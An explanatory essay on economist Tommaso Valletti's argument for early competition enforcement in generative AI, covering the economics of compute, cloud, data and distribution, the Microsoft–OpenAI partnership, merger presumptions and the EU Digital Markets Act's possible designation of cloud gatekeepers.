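# Tommaso Valletti on competition policy and foundation models

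## Who is Tommaso Valletti, and why does he want early action on AI?

Tommaso Valletti is an Italian economist at Imperial College London who studies competition between firms and how governments should police it. From 2016 to 2019 he was chief competition economist at the European Commission, the EU body that reviews large mergers and acts against firms that abuse a dominant position. He thinks regulators waited too long to act against the big internet platforms and should not make the same mistake with generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or computer code. Most of his work concerns platforms and mergers, and he has spoken about AI only briefly, so readers have to infer the rest of his argument from his views on older markets.

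### An academic in Brussels

Valletti studied engineering in Turin, then turned to economics and took a doctorate at the London School of Economics, according to IEP Bocconi's *Valletti, Tommaso*. His field is industrial organisation, the study of markets in which individual firms are big enough to affect the market. Imperial Business School's *Tommaso Valletti*, a profile written soon after he returned to London, mentions his research on how broadband affects house prices and voter turnout, and his plan to study the markets in which Google and Facebook compete for people's attention.

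In Brussels he led the economic analysis of mergers such as Siemens/Alstom and of antitrust cases such as Google Android, according to a biography in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. His first big cases were two mergers in agricultural chemicals, Dow/DuPont and Bayer/Monsanto. A competition authority must present a theory of harm, which explains how a deal would damage competition. The usual concern is higher prices, but Valletti's team argued that these mergers might reduce innovation. Rivals spend on research partly to win customers from each other. Once they merge, a new product that wins those customers takes sales from another product with the same owner, so the incentive to innovate weakens. Valletti worked out the theory with Giulio Federico and Greg Langus. Under the theory, according to the wiki biography *Tommaso Valletti*, consumers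 lose if the merger brings no efficiencies and there are no spillovers, meaning benefits from one firm's research that reach others.

The reaction to these cases did much to turn him into a critic of the system he worked in. Valletti told Nicholas Shaxson in *The European System of Monopoly*, an interview for an anti-monopoly campaign group's newsletter, that the other side paid academics to find second-order flaws in the analysis, and that conference speakers mocked the Commission for gazing into a crystal ball. Consultants would suggest efficiencies that a merger might conceivably bring, and the authority then had to disprove them. His team had 30 people, while Google, Facebook or Amazon could put hundreds on a case. He also blamed the Commission's competition department. He thinks an authority that never loses is not ambitious enough, but the stigma of losing in court was so strong there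 that officials avoided novel cases.

Valletti told Shaxson that firms notify the Commission of about 400 deals a year, and that it examines perhaps 30 in depth, attaches conditions to 15 and often blocks none. He also said that the five largest American technology companies bought more than 1,000 firms in 20 years, and that authorities blocked none of these purchases and did not assess 97% of them. A low rate of refusals does not prove lax enforcement, since most mergers are harmless and firms may never propose the ones they expect an authority to fight. That defence is weaker for the technology deals, because authorities did not check whether most of them were harmless.

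Valletti also told Shaxson that officials have to decide within a limited time, whereas academics can always ask for more research. For example, final proof that face masks work in a pandemic may come too late. He was similarly impatient about Big Tech in the Imperial Business School profile, saying the firms had broken privacy, tax and competition rules while everyone else had "become very passive". Van Dorpe, in *Maverick economist Tommaso Valletti*, counts him among the first to raise the alarm about these firms from inside the Commission.

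### Foundation models, market power and the timing of rules

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data. Developers can build many different products on the same model, such as a chatbot, a legal search tool and a programming assistant. Supplying these products requires chips, cloud computing, data, models, applications and channels that reach users. These layers make up the AI stack, and a firm that is strong in one layer may be able to gain power in the next.

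Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or exclude rivals without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. Even a firm with most of the sales in a market has little market power if its customers can easily switch and new suppliers can enter.

Authorities can act against market power before or after it does damage. In enforcement after the fact (ex post), the authority investigates a firm it suspects, works out which products compete with one another and shows that the conduct did harm. This fits the remedy to the case, but it is slow. The European Commission's case against the chipmaker Intel took 24 years, as Cowan, Ormosi and Perkins (2024) point out in *New directions in competition policy*. An ex ante rule imposes a duty in advance, without proof of harm in the particular case. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), for example, uses simple thresholds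 such as revenue and market capitalisation to identify the largest platforms, then sets out what they must and must not do. Such rules are faster, but they may forbid something harmless. Merger control, the review of acquisitions by a competition authority, has features of both approaches, because officials look ahead but assess each deal individually.

### What he has said about AI

Valletti's traceable statements on AI come from four occasions between April 2023 and January 2025 and would fill about a page. He did not propose a specific measure for foundation models on any of those occasions. He may have said more since then, or in Italian.

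In April 2023, at a Stigler Center conference, Valletti interviewed Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who was then chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division. In ProMarket's transcript, he asks her whether AI raises classic issues for an enforcer or new ones, but doesn't give his own answer.

Valletti took a position on 12 July 2023, when he opened a webinar of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists whose competition policy group he led. The transcript, CEPR's *GEN AI & Market Power* (2023), starts partway through his introduction. He said that people had argued twenty years earlier about internet platforms, as they were now arguing about AI, that it was too early to assess them and better to wait and see. But "we are 20 years later, and market power has happened", he said. He concluded that the assessment of "Type 1 vs Type 2 errors"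 should tilt "in a certain direction".

A Type 1 error here is a mistaken intervention, in which the authority acts against a firm or a deal that would have done no harm. A Type 2 error is a missed monopoly, in which the authority holds back and harm follows. Valletti did not say which way he wanted to shift the balance between them, but given what he had just said about waiting, the only plausible reading is that authorities should accept more mistaken interventions in order to miss fewer monopolies.

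Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, voiced the sharpest disagreement of the session. He thought it almost certain that people would see in 20 years that the next big monopolists had started around 2023, but he doubted that anyone could say which firms these would be. Two decades earlier, he would never have picked Apple to become the largest company in the world. In his view, the winning firm solves a problem the new technology creates, as Google did when the internet produced more information than people could sort. Acting early might only delay finding out which firm that will be.

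Cristina Caffarra, the competition economist who chaired the session, then asked Valletti for his reaction. He said Gans had made him "a bit sad". Gans joked that he liked the new monopolies because they were exciting, and Valletti replied that they were exciting for the monopolist. He asked whether a society should be happy with a model of innovation that goes "from monopoly to monopoly", when people will increasingly depend on these technologies to communicate and trade.

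Valletti was objecting to the succession of monopolies itself, even if every incumbent eventually falls, which is a different complaint from the one about waiting. Some economists see little wrong with such a succession, provided that each monopoly has to beat the last with something better. Athey, who was also on the panel, rejected the premise. She thought a somewhat concentrated market could still hold several competing firms if authorities used their tools earlier and more assertively.

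His next recorded remark on the subject came at a Brussels conference on 31 January 2024, where The Capitol Forum's *From Price to Power* (2024) lists him on a panel. In a single line, he said that AI needs hardware, cloud computing and data, and named or counted the few companies that supply each. This is a paraphrase from the notes of an attendee, ian, in *Cristina Caffarra's annual competition-fest today in Brussels*. In March 2024 he also introduced a webinar that dealt partly with AI, but the published transcript, CEPR's *Reinvigorating Antitrust* (2024), omits his words.

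On 14 January 2025 he returned to AI in a column, one of four in ProMarket's *The Trends and Cases That Will Define European Antitrust in 2025*. He mostly laments the state of European competition policy, which he calls moribund. His one warning about AI is against public subsidies for incumbents, which would be early action of the wrong kind. If European governments give money and data to "the usual Big Tech", he wrote, they will strangle local start-ups and leave the EU and the UK dependent on foreign companies for decades.

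### The two errors in numbers

Valletti has put no figures on the two kinds of error. The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning, and the formula is not his. Let H be the cost of a missed monopoly, C the cost of a mistaken intervention, and p the probability that a monopoly will arise if nobody acts. Suppose for the moment that intervention always works. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × H, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Acting is the better choice when

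p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If a missed monopoly and a mistaken intervention do equal harm, the authority should act only when monopoly is more likely than not. If a missed monopoly does three times as much harm, the threshold drops to 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. Intervening can then be justified even if most interventions turn out to be mistaken, so uncertainty about whether a monopoly will form is not enough reason to wait.

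The threshold for intervening depends on the ratio of H to C, and a respectable tradition holds that C is larger. Cowan and colleagues quote the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook, who wrote in 1984 that the economy "corrects monopoly more readily than it corrects judicial errors". If a mistaken intervention does three times as much damage as a missed monopoly, the threshold rises to 75%.

Valletti's general writings suggest that he would make H large, because he includes politics in it, and C small. In the 2025 column, he argues that the founders of antitrust feared what market power would do to democracy and cared much less about prices rising by 2 or 3%. On C, he challenges readers to name one case in the EU or the UK where blocking or modifying a merger prevented investment, innovation or jobs. This challenge is weaker than it looks, because by his own figures the EU has blocked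 only about one merger a year over 30 years, which leaves few cases where such a loss could have shown up. An innovation that never happened is also hard to identify, and the political part of H is no easier to measure.

The argument also depends on the harm being hard to reverse. If H is three times C and an authority that waits can later undo two thirds of the damage, waiting puts only a third of H at risk, which equals C, and the threshold rises from 25% back to 50%. For platforms, the evidence favours Valletti. Cowan and colleagues list economies of scale, incumbents' stores of data, users' reluctance to switch, and network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it. They conclude that such markets are unlikely to correct themselves quickly. Two of the three authors have ties to economic consultancies, which Valletti accuses of obstructing enforcement, so they are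 not his natural allies. The analogy with platforms cannot show whether foundation models share these features.

Gans questions the assumption that intervention works. He told the CEPR webinar that uncertainty can also be a reason not to intervene, because an authority that does not know where the market is going may focus on the wrong things and end up protecting the incumbents it meant to expose to competition. Heavy compliance duties, for instance, can burden a start-up more than a company with a large legal department. If intervention prevents only half of the harm, the threshold becomes C / (C + H/2), which is 40% when H is three times C. If it prevents none, or strengthens the incumbent, no probability of monopoly is high enough to justify it. Gans could therefore be nearly sure that monopolies were coming and still prefer to wait. The number of new entrants also reassured him, and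 he said he would act once incumbents seemed to be slowing the technology down.

Valletti did not answer this point at the webinar, but Athey's remarks there suggest a partial answer. She said that a change of technology briefly gives other firms a chance to take the lead in a market, and that an authority that misses this chance may wait a long time for another. She also described how incumbents keep their lead by buying young rivals, tying customers into long contracts and making it hard to switch. An authority can watch for those tactics without knowing who the next Google will be. Athey shared some of Gans's caution and warned that rules written for other purposes, such as safety, must not keep new firms out.

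## Where does market power in generative AI come from?

Valletti's comparison with the internet platforms holds only if something in generative AI lets a few firms gain and keep market power. He has barely said what that might be. In a one-line remark in Brussels he named hardware, cloud computing and data, but the attendee's note of it doesn't include how these would lead to market power. Andreas Mundt, president of Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, offered the fullest list of anyone who spoke alongside Valletti, at the webinar Valletti opened in July 2023.

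According to CEPR's transcript, Mundt concluded that AI was much more likely to reinforce the established firms than to replace them, though he allowed that large models might become platforms in their own right, a bit like operating systems. He said the established firms had the cloud computing, the models, the applications and the money, as well as more and fresher data than anyone else. As an example of their spending, he mentioned reports that Microsoft had put hundreds of millions of dollars into equipping its cloud service, Azure, for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. He also expected AI to go mostly into products these firms already owned, such as search engines and office software. Mundt added two sources of power to Valletti's three: distribution through existing products, and vertical integration, which is one firm's ownership or control of several successive layers of the AI stack.

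### Computing power

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost of a foundation model into a large fixed cost to train it, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each field of use, and a low cost each time someone uses it. Suppose that training costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. A developer with 10 million customers needs $120 from each of them to break even in a year, while one with 100 million needs only $30. The smaller developer can therefore lose to the larger one even if its model is equally good. The same model can also be used for tasks as different as checking computer code and planning a holiday, so the larger developer can spread its training cost over many industries.

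Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures that fit this pattern when it prepared to go public in October 2026. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The development spending does not depend on how many customers Anthropic has, but it recurs with every new model.

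Costs like these can tip a market, where one or two firms pull ahead and the rest give up. If the market's total revenue minus running costs is S, and each competitor must spend F on development, at most S/F firms can break even. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced systems had roughly tripled each year. If F tripled each year while S only doubled, a market with room for nine developers would have room for six after one year and four after two. If S also tripled, all nine could stay. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

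They also tested the analogy with platforms. They argue that platform markets often went through years of crowded, loss-making competition before a shake-out left one or a few winners, for much the same reasons that Cowan and colleagues list. Foundation models have similar economies of scale, and their users are similarly reluctant to switch. Network effects are much weaker, since one ChatGPT user gains little when others join, and user data is not the main source of improvement. However, a laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and so build the next model faster, an advantage platforms did not have. Valletti's analogy is therefore only partly right, and it fails on network effects, which did much to protect social networks.

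Much of the development money goes to chips, a market that one supplier dominates. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, put Nvidia's share of AI chips at 80–92%. The 92% figure comes from an article on graphics cards for PCs, so the estimate of 80–90% for training chips, which they also cite, is safer. Nvidia's position owes a lot to CUDA, the software programmers use to run code on its chips. Researchers have built their tools around CUDA, and a developer who moves to another chip has to rework those tools. Küsters and Kullas consider Google's own chips, called TPUs, the most serious alternative.

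### Cloud computing

Most developers rent their chips from hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Data centres have economies of scale, and only the biggest firms can reliably secure enough electricity for them. Switching cloud providers is expensive, so a rival has to beat the incumbent's price by more than the cost of switching. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, point to fees for taking data out, restrictions in proprietary software, and bundles that tie cloud services to other products.

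Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, puts their share at 67% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that jump may come from a change in what Synergy counts. Amazon lost two points over the year and Google gained two, so Microsoft would otherwise have had to gain about four.

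New firms do enter the cloud market. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and became one of the ten largest cloud companies, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. Its revenue is still little more than 1% of the market.

A big enough customer can also make itself harder to lock in to one supplier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic buys computing capacity from all three hyperscalers and has written software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. By the company's account, this took years of heavy investment, so few start-ups could copy it.

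### Data

Mundt told the webinar, "You need data, you need data, you need data." As developers run out of good public text, a firm with private data can train on material its rivals cannot get. A better model then attracts more users, who generate more data. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe Google, Meta and Microsoft using data from Gmail, Facebook and LinkedIn in this way. Publishers have begun to charge for their content. Küsters and Kullas cite reports that Amazon pays the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year, and that OpenAI agreed to give News Corp more than $250 million over five years in cash and credits.

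A start-up would struggle to pay such prices, but they are small compared with the cost of computing. The News Corp deal averages about $50 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spent each day on computing and infrastructure for development in early 2026. Lawsuits can cost more. Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in September 2025, or about $3,000 a work.

Several things weaken the advantage of owning data. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which models produce. Gans has shown in later work, which Korinek and Vipra discuss, that a lagging firm can gain more from extra data than the leader if returns to data diminish fast enough. Athey told the webinar that small companies used to have too little data to train AI systems but could now combine a ready-made model with a small data set of their own. Küsters and Kullas rate the concern about data as moderate, only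 slightly greater than in 2024. Of the three inputs Valletti named, data now looks the weakest source of market power.

### Distribution through existing products

A good model still has to reach users. A company that owns a search engine, an office suite or a phone's operating system can make its own model the default there at little cost, and many people never change a default. Rivals have to persuade those people to switch, or pay for placement. Valletti knows the tactic from the Google Android case, which dealt with Google's requirement that phone makers pre-install its search app. Mundt applied the point to AI, but none of Valletti's traceable remarks does.

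Developers without such products often sell through companies that have them. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026).

Companies that reach users early benefit from their habits. Küsters and Kullas cite Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Closed models, which only their owners can distribute, had 80% of the usage at about six times the price of open ones, and users often chose them even when an open model was cheaper and better. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market, but its customers can switch models easily, and ordinary office workers probably switch less.

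Such habits may matter more than the inputs Valletti listed. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) places the greatest risks of tipping and lock-in downstream, in the layers closest to users, rather than upstream in chips, cloud computing and data. It singles out phones, because their makers are building models into the operating system, and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for users. An agent that books travel and answers messages needs access to other apps, and the owner of the operating system controls that access. The agent also collects information about its user, who cannot take their conversation history to a competing service.

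Küsters and Kullas nevertheless think computing needs the most urgent attention. The two judgements are compatible if power over chips and cloud computing already exists, while power over agents is still forming. The winner downstream also won't necessarily be an old incumbent. In October 2025 OpenAI began to let companies such as Booking.com and Spotify offer their services inside ChatGPT, which could make ChatGPT the kind of platform Valletti regrets having let grow.

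### Vertical integration and foreclosure

Foreclosure means shutting rivals out by denying or worsening their access to an input or to customers. In an invented example, a cloud company sells computing to a model developer and also sells its own model. The developer has $100 million in annual revenue and buys $50 million of computing a year from the cloud company, which makes a 30% profit on it. The cloud company then starts to deliver new chips late. The developer's service slows down, it loses a fifth of its business, and it buys $10 million less computing, which costs the cloud company $3 million in profit. But the customers who left were spending $20 million, so if half the revenue from the cloud company's own model is profit, it can gain up to $10 million. The delay is profitable if more than 30% of those customers switch to its model.

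The strategy fails if the developer can easily take its computing elsewhere, because then its customers stay and the cloud company just loses $15 million. Owning shares in the developer also weakens the incentive. The developer loses $20 million of revenue and saves $10 million on computing, so an investor with a 14% stake loses $1.4 million. The cloud company would then have to win 44% of the departing customers. Google owns roughly 14% of Anthropic and in April 2026 committed up to $40 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). Common ownership can also help customers. Korinek and Vipra point out that an integrated firm need not add separate profit margins on computing and the model, so it may charge less.

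Anthropic has told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. Forlini quotes its warning that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it orders. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to list every conceivable risk, so the warning is evidence that the three could foreclose Anthropic, not that they have tried to.

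Anthropic depends heavily on its competitors for computing power. It has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases, according to Kahn, and at least $389.9 billion of this will go to Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all of which develop their own models. Anthropic is now leasing data centres of its own to reduce this reliance, but Google and Amazon are among its largest infrastructure partners.

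### Gans's case from entry

Gans judged the same industry healthy in 2023. OpenAI was itself a new firm, and Anthropic and the Toronto developer Cohere were following. He thought such entrants could build models for a fraction of the cost. He added that large incumbents had seemed likely to dominate new technologies before, as when people expected the big telephone companies to control the internet. He also did not think that Microsoft was slowing OpenAI down, which was his test for acting. *Competition in generative artificial intelligence foundation models*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, similarly judged the barriers to entry low or surmountable, though it expected that dominant firms might later lock users in. Mundt disagreed, replying that OpenAI's arrival was "only the entry of a tool", with a big company behind it.

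Gans also said, incorrectly, that there was "no exclusivity" between Microsoft and OpenAI. Six months earlier, Microsoft (2023) had described itself as OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider" and said Azure would power all of its research, products and services for developers. OpenAI announced the same arrangement. *AI Partnerships Beyond Control*, by Groza, dates the exclusivity to Microsoft's first investment in 2019. Korinek and Vipra thought it gave Microsoft enough leverage to strangle OpenAI once Microsoft began to develop competing models.

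The mistake weakens Gans's main example, because an entrant that may buy its most important input from only one incumbent is not very independent. Later events fit his view better. In June 2024 Microsoft allowed an exception so that OpenAI could use computing from Oracle, and in January 2025 it gave up exclusivity over new capacity in return for a right of first refusal. In April 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement that lets it serve customers through any cloud company, although Azure remains its primary partner. No authority ordered these changes, though several had examined the partnership. But Groza notes that commentators blamed a shortage of computing for tension between the two firms before the Oracle deal. If they were right, the contract had been holding OpenAI back, which Gans said would worry him.

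### The forecasts of 2023 and the market of late 2026

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told the webinar that foundation models might become a duopoly of Microsoft and OpenAI against Google, because building them took such vast resources. He called this only a possibility, and it has not happened. By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field a year earlier. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the leaders.

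Acemoglu was still nearly right. OpenAI and Google remain among the top three developers, and Google owns a substantial part of the third. In 2023 Gans rightly named Anthropic as a serious entrant, but competing has been expensive. The company has committed $542–567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is closer to what Gans had in mind. It trained its V3 model for a reported $5.6 million, though such estimates usually leave out trial runs.

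Both stories can be true because the cost of matching an existing model falls while the cost of building the best one rises. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A newcomer can therefore sell last year's capability cheaply, which limits what the leaders can charge for it. Overtaking the leaders takes far more computing power, most of which comes from a handful of suppliers.

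So models look contestable for now. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, although the company increasingly offers discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, the kind of tie Athey had warned about. Today's rivalry doesn't refute Valletti, because the platform markets were also crowded before they consolidated.

Chips and cloud computing look much less contestable. Nvidia has kept its position despite serious competitors, and the hyperscalers' combined share has risen during a boom that also brought in new cloud companies. Mundt expected AI to strengthen firms that were already strong, and so far this has been truer of cloud computing than of models. In applications, a start-up can easily launch a product on someone else's model, but many people will find it through phone operating systems, office suites and search engines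 owned by a few large firms.

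## How would his approach apply to AI deals and to the Digital Markets Act?

Valletti has proposed rules for mergers by very large companies, but he has not applied them to foundation models in any traceable statement, so applying them to AI is inference. The rules would stop a hyperscaler from buying a leading model developer, but they would barely affect the partnerships that hyperscalers have formed instead.

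### Make, don't buy

Valletti proposes a structural presumption, a rule that treats a merger as harmful once concentration passes a set level, unless the firms show otherwise. He wrote a policy paper on it with Filippo Lancieri, a competition scholar, and explained it at length in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Structural Presumption for Merger Review* (2023). He starts from the standard economic result that a merger between competitors harms consumers unless it brings efficiencies. The largest firms are the most likely to have market power and can do the most damage with it, so he wants authorities to concentrate their limited staff on them. He says such firms should "make, don't buy", which would still let them grow by developing their own products. He would rather stop mergers than punish abuses later, since the Commission's Google Shopping case alone took seven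 years.

Valletti would decide which firms are big enough using revenue, market capitalisation and user numbers, as the DMA does, but would add profit margins. He would also look at the price of the deal. When Microsoft offered $69 billion for the games company Activision, he thought the sum alone should raise questions. An authority could subtract the value of the target's tangible assets from the price to see how much the buyer was paying for everything else.

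His last indicator is the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Five firms with 20% each give an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, it rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. Merging firms can lower the index by arguing that they compete in a wider market, so Valletti would take industry figures from national statistics offices. This would avoid a lot of argument over market definition, but official categories are broad, and concentration in software as a whole is a poor guide to concentration among foundation model developers.

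Valletti's presumption would depend more on the buyer's size than on whether the two companies compete. Once a company passes the threshold in its core business, the presumption would cover anything it buys, even in an unrelated market, as when Amazon bought the grocer Whole Foods. It would also apply if a cloud company above the threshold bought a model developer but had no model of its own. A rule based only on market shares would miss that purchase because it would add nothing to the index.

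The firms could try to rebut the presumption, but Valletti would put the burden of proof on them because they know their industry, while officials also have to deal with others, such as cement and medicines. He might accept a deal between firms with strongly complementary products, or one that relieved a shortage of finance. For the very largest buyers, he would make rebuttal almost impossible. He thinks such a rule would have stopped Facebook from buying WhatsApp. Facebook was already dominant in social networks, and data from Onavo, an app it had bought, showed that WhatsApp was doing much better than Facebook's own Messenger.

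Investors often object that founders need large companies to buy them out. Valletti answers that a start-up with only one or two possible buyers gets a poor price, and he cites research by Luigi Zingales and others that found venture capital avoids areas near a dominant platform. His answer is less convincing for foundation models, because their developers need huge sums long before anyone buys them out, and few investors other than the hyperscalers can also supply the computing power.

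In a May 2020 column with Caffarra and the economist Gregory Crawford for CEPR's policy site VoxEU, Valletti gave another reason for making rather than buying. In a killer acquisition, the buyer shuts down the product it bought. They described a reverse killer acquisition, in which the buyer keeps that product and drops its own effort to build a competing one. Customers then have one product when they might have had two. The loss is hard to prove because the authority has to show that the buyer would otherwise have built something good enough to compete.

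### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft would exceed any size threshold Valletti might choose, so his presumption would apply if Microsoft tried to buy OpenAI. It has never tried to do so, but it committed about $13 billion in return for a share of OpenAI's future profits and the exclusive cloud contract.

The theory of reverse killer acquisitions fits Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI better than the presumption does, though Valletti has not made the connection in any traceable statement. Microsoft had its own language models, including a very large one it built with Nvidia in 2021, but it based its main AI products on OpenAI's. Their agreement also barred Microsoft from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most work. The companies lifted that restriction in October 2025, two months after Microsoft released new models from its own laboratory.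 The investment may therefore have delayed serious competition from Microsoft by several years.

An internal Microsoft email, which became public in the US case against Google, is evidence against this reading. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, warned in the June 2019 email that the company was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. If Microsoft could not have caught up alone, it gave up little by investing, and its money helped to create a strong competitor to Google. A supporter of Valletti could reply that a company with Microsoft's resources should have had to try to catch up on its own.

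Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, shortly after Microsoft helped restore Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. UK merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy, de facto control of that policy and a controlling interest. A step from one level to the next can count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. It took into account that OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing. A CMA official stressed that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

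By then the CMA could no longer refer the 2019 step for a full investigation, because it normally has only four months to do so after a deal is completed and made public. Few people in 2019 would have thought a research laboratory with no products worth a merger case. The episode supports Valletti's complaint about waiting, but also Gans's doubt that officials can tell early which firms will matter.

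Even with more time, Valletti's presumption would not have settled the case, because it covers acquisitions, and Microsoft had a minority interest and a cloud contract. His preference for contracts over mergers widens the gap. He would ask a large buyer why it could not get the same benefits from an arm's-length contract, and Microsoft could answer that it had used a contract. He cites the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, who argued that firms can now write such detailed contracts that a merger mainly adds the ability to abuse market power. But an exclusive contract can also shut out rivals, especially when the supplier has influence over the customer. To cover AI partnerships, the presumption would have to apply once a firm gains material influence over another, and a separate rule would have to limit exclusivity. Authorities can stretch merger law a little. The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring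 of most of the staff of the start-up Inflection as a merger, though it then cleared the deal, which Caffarra criticised.

The partnership has loosened since the CMA's decision. In October 2025 Microsoft took a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured business and gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing capacity. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Since the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft has had less exclusivity, but it holds a conventional shareholding in OpenAI and has it as a very large customer.

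A full merger would have been harder to loosen. In *Unscrambling the Eggs* (2021), Valletti and John Kwoka, an economist at Northeastern University, wrote that authorities rarely undo completed mergers, partly because of a belief that merged businesses are too entangled to separate. They thought this exaggerated, because companies often sell or spin off divisions for their own reasons. Courts are another obstacle. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, by then 13 and 11 years old, finding that the company did not have a monopoly now that it competed with TikTok and YouTube. Valletti thinks break-ups are feasible, but their rarity strengthens his case for early action.

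### How the DMA works, and his view of it

Unlike merger control, the DMA regulates what a company does with its position, however it got there. It applies to core platform services, which include search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. A gatekeeper is a company that the European Commission has designated for at least one of these services. At the end of 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services between them, according to the Commission.

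The Commission usually designates a company as a gatekeeper because it meets numerical thresholds. The company must have annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, and have reached those numbers in each of the last three financial years. A company that meets the thresholds can argue that it is not a gatekeeper, but it has to produce the evidence. This is close to the structural presumption Valletti wants for mergers.

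The Commission can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, after a qualitative investigation. It must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU market, that its service is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and that its position is entrenched and durable. The Commission did this in 2024 for Apple's iPadOS, which had too few end users to meet the thresholds but far more business users than they required.

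Valletti discussed the DMA in November 2021, before it became law, in an interview for Euractiv's podcast The Tech Brief. The topics included killer acquisitions, the law's scope and the risks that might make it less effective. In 2023 he told The Capitol Forum that the DMA's designation criteria showed how authorities could define large firms with simple figures. He did not call for extending the DMA to AI on either occasion or in any other traceable statement.

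His general position suggests how he might change the law. He thinks a company that is dominant in one core business should face a presumption against any acquisition it makes. The DMA only requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, and it lets the Commission temporarily ban acquisitions only after systematic breaches. The Commission also designates gatekeepers service by service, so Amazon's cloud business needed a separate investigation even though Amazon has been a gatekeeper for its marketplace since 2023.

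### Are cloud companies gatekeepers?

The Commission opened that investigation in November 2025, with a parallel one into Microsoft. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the two largest cloud services in the EU, should both be designated (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that customers face high costs to leave either service, that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud company, and that AWS and Azure had captured much of the new demand from AI. The Commission named no partners in the announcement, but Microsoft's best-known one is OpenAI. A partnership that fell outside merger control may therefore count as evidence under the DMA.

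According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stan (2026), *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, the Commission planned to make a final decision in November 2026, though the date could slip. There was no public sign of a decision by early December. If the Commission confirms its view, Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply. They could then be fined up to 10% of global sales for a breach and up to 20% for repeated breaches.

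The main legal objection is that the DMA was built for platforms that bring two groups together, as an app store connects developers with phone owners. A bank may run its app on Azure, but its customers deal only with the bank. Dirk Auer argues in *Commission's Bid to Label AWS and Azure as Gatekeepers Misreads Cloud Competition* (2026) that cloud computing has no end users in the law's sense. His publisher, the International Center for Law & Economics, is a research centre that often opposes such regulation. Manganelli similarly argues in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* (2026) that cloud computing is a vertical pipeline that does not fit the DMA's two-sided logic, but he wants rules for "cloud neutrality".

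The Commission replies that AWS and Azure are still gateways because businesses reach their customers through them. The law gives this some support, since it lists cloud computing among the services it can cover. Even ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* accepts that cloud services are eligible, but it argues that the Commission has confused gatekeeping with size and must still prove each condition.

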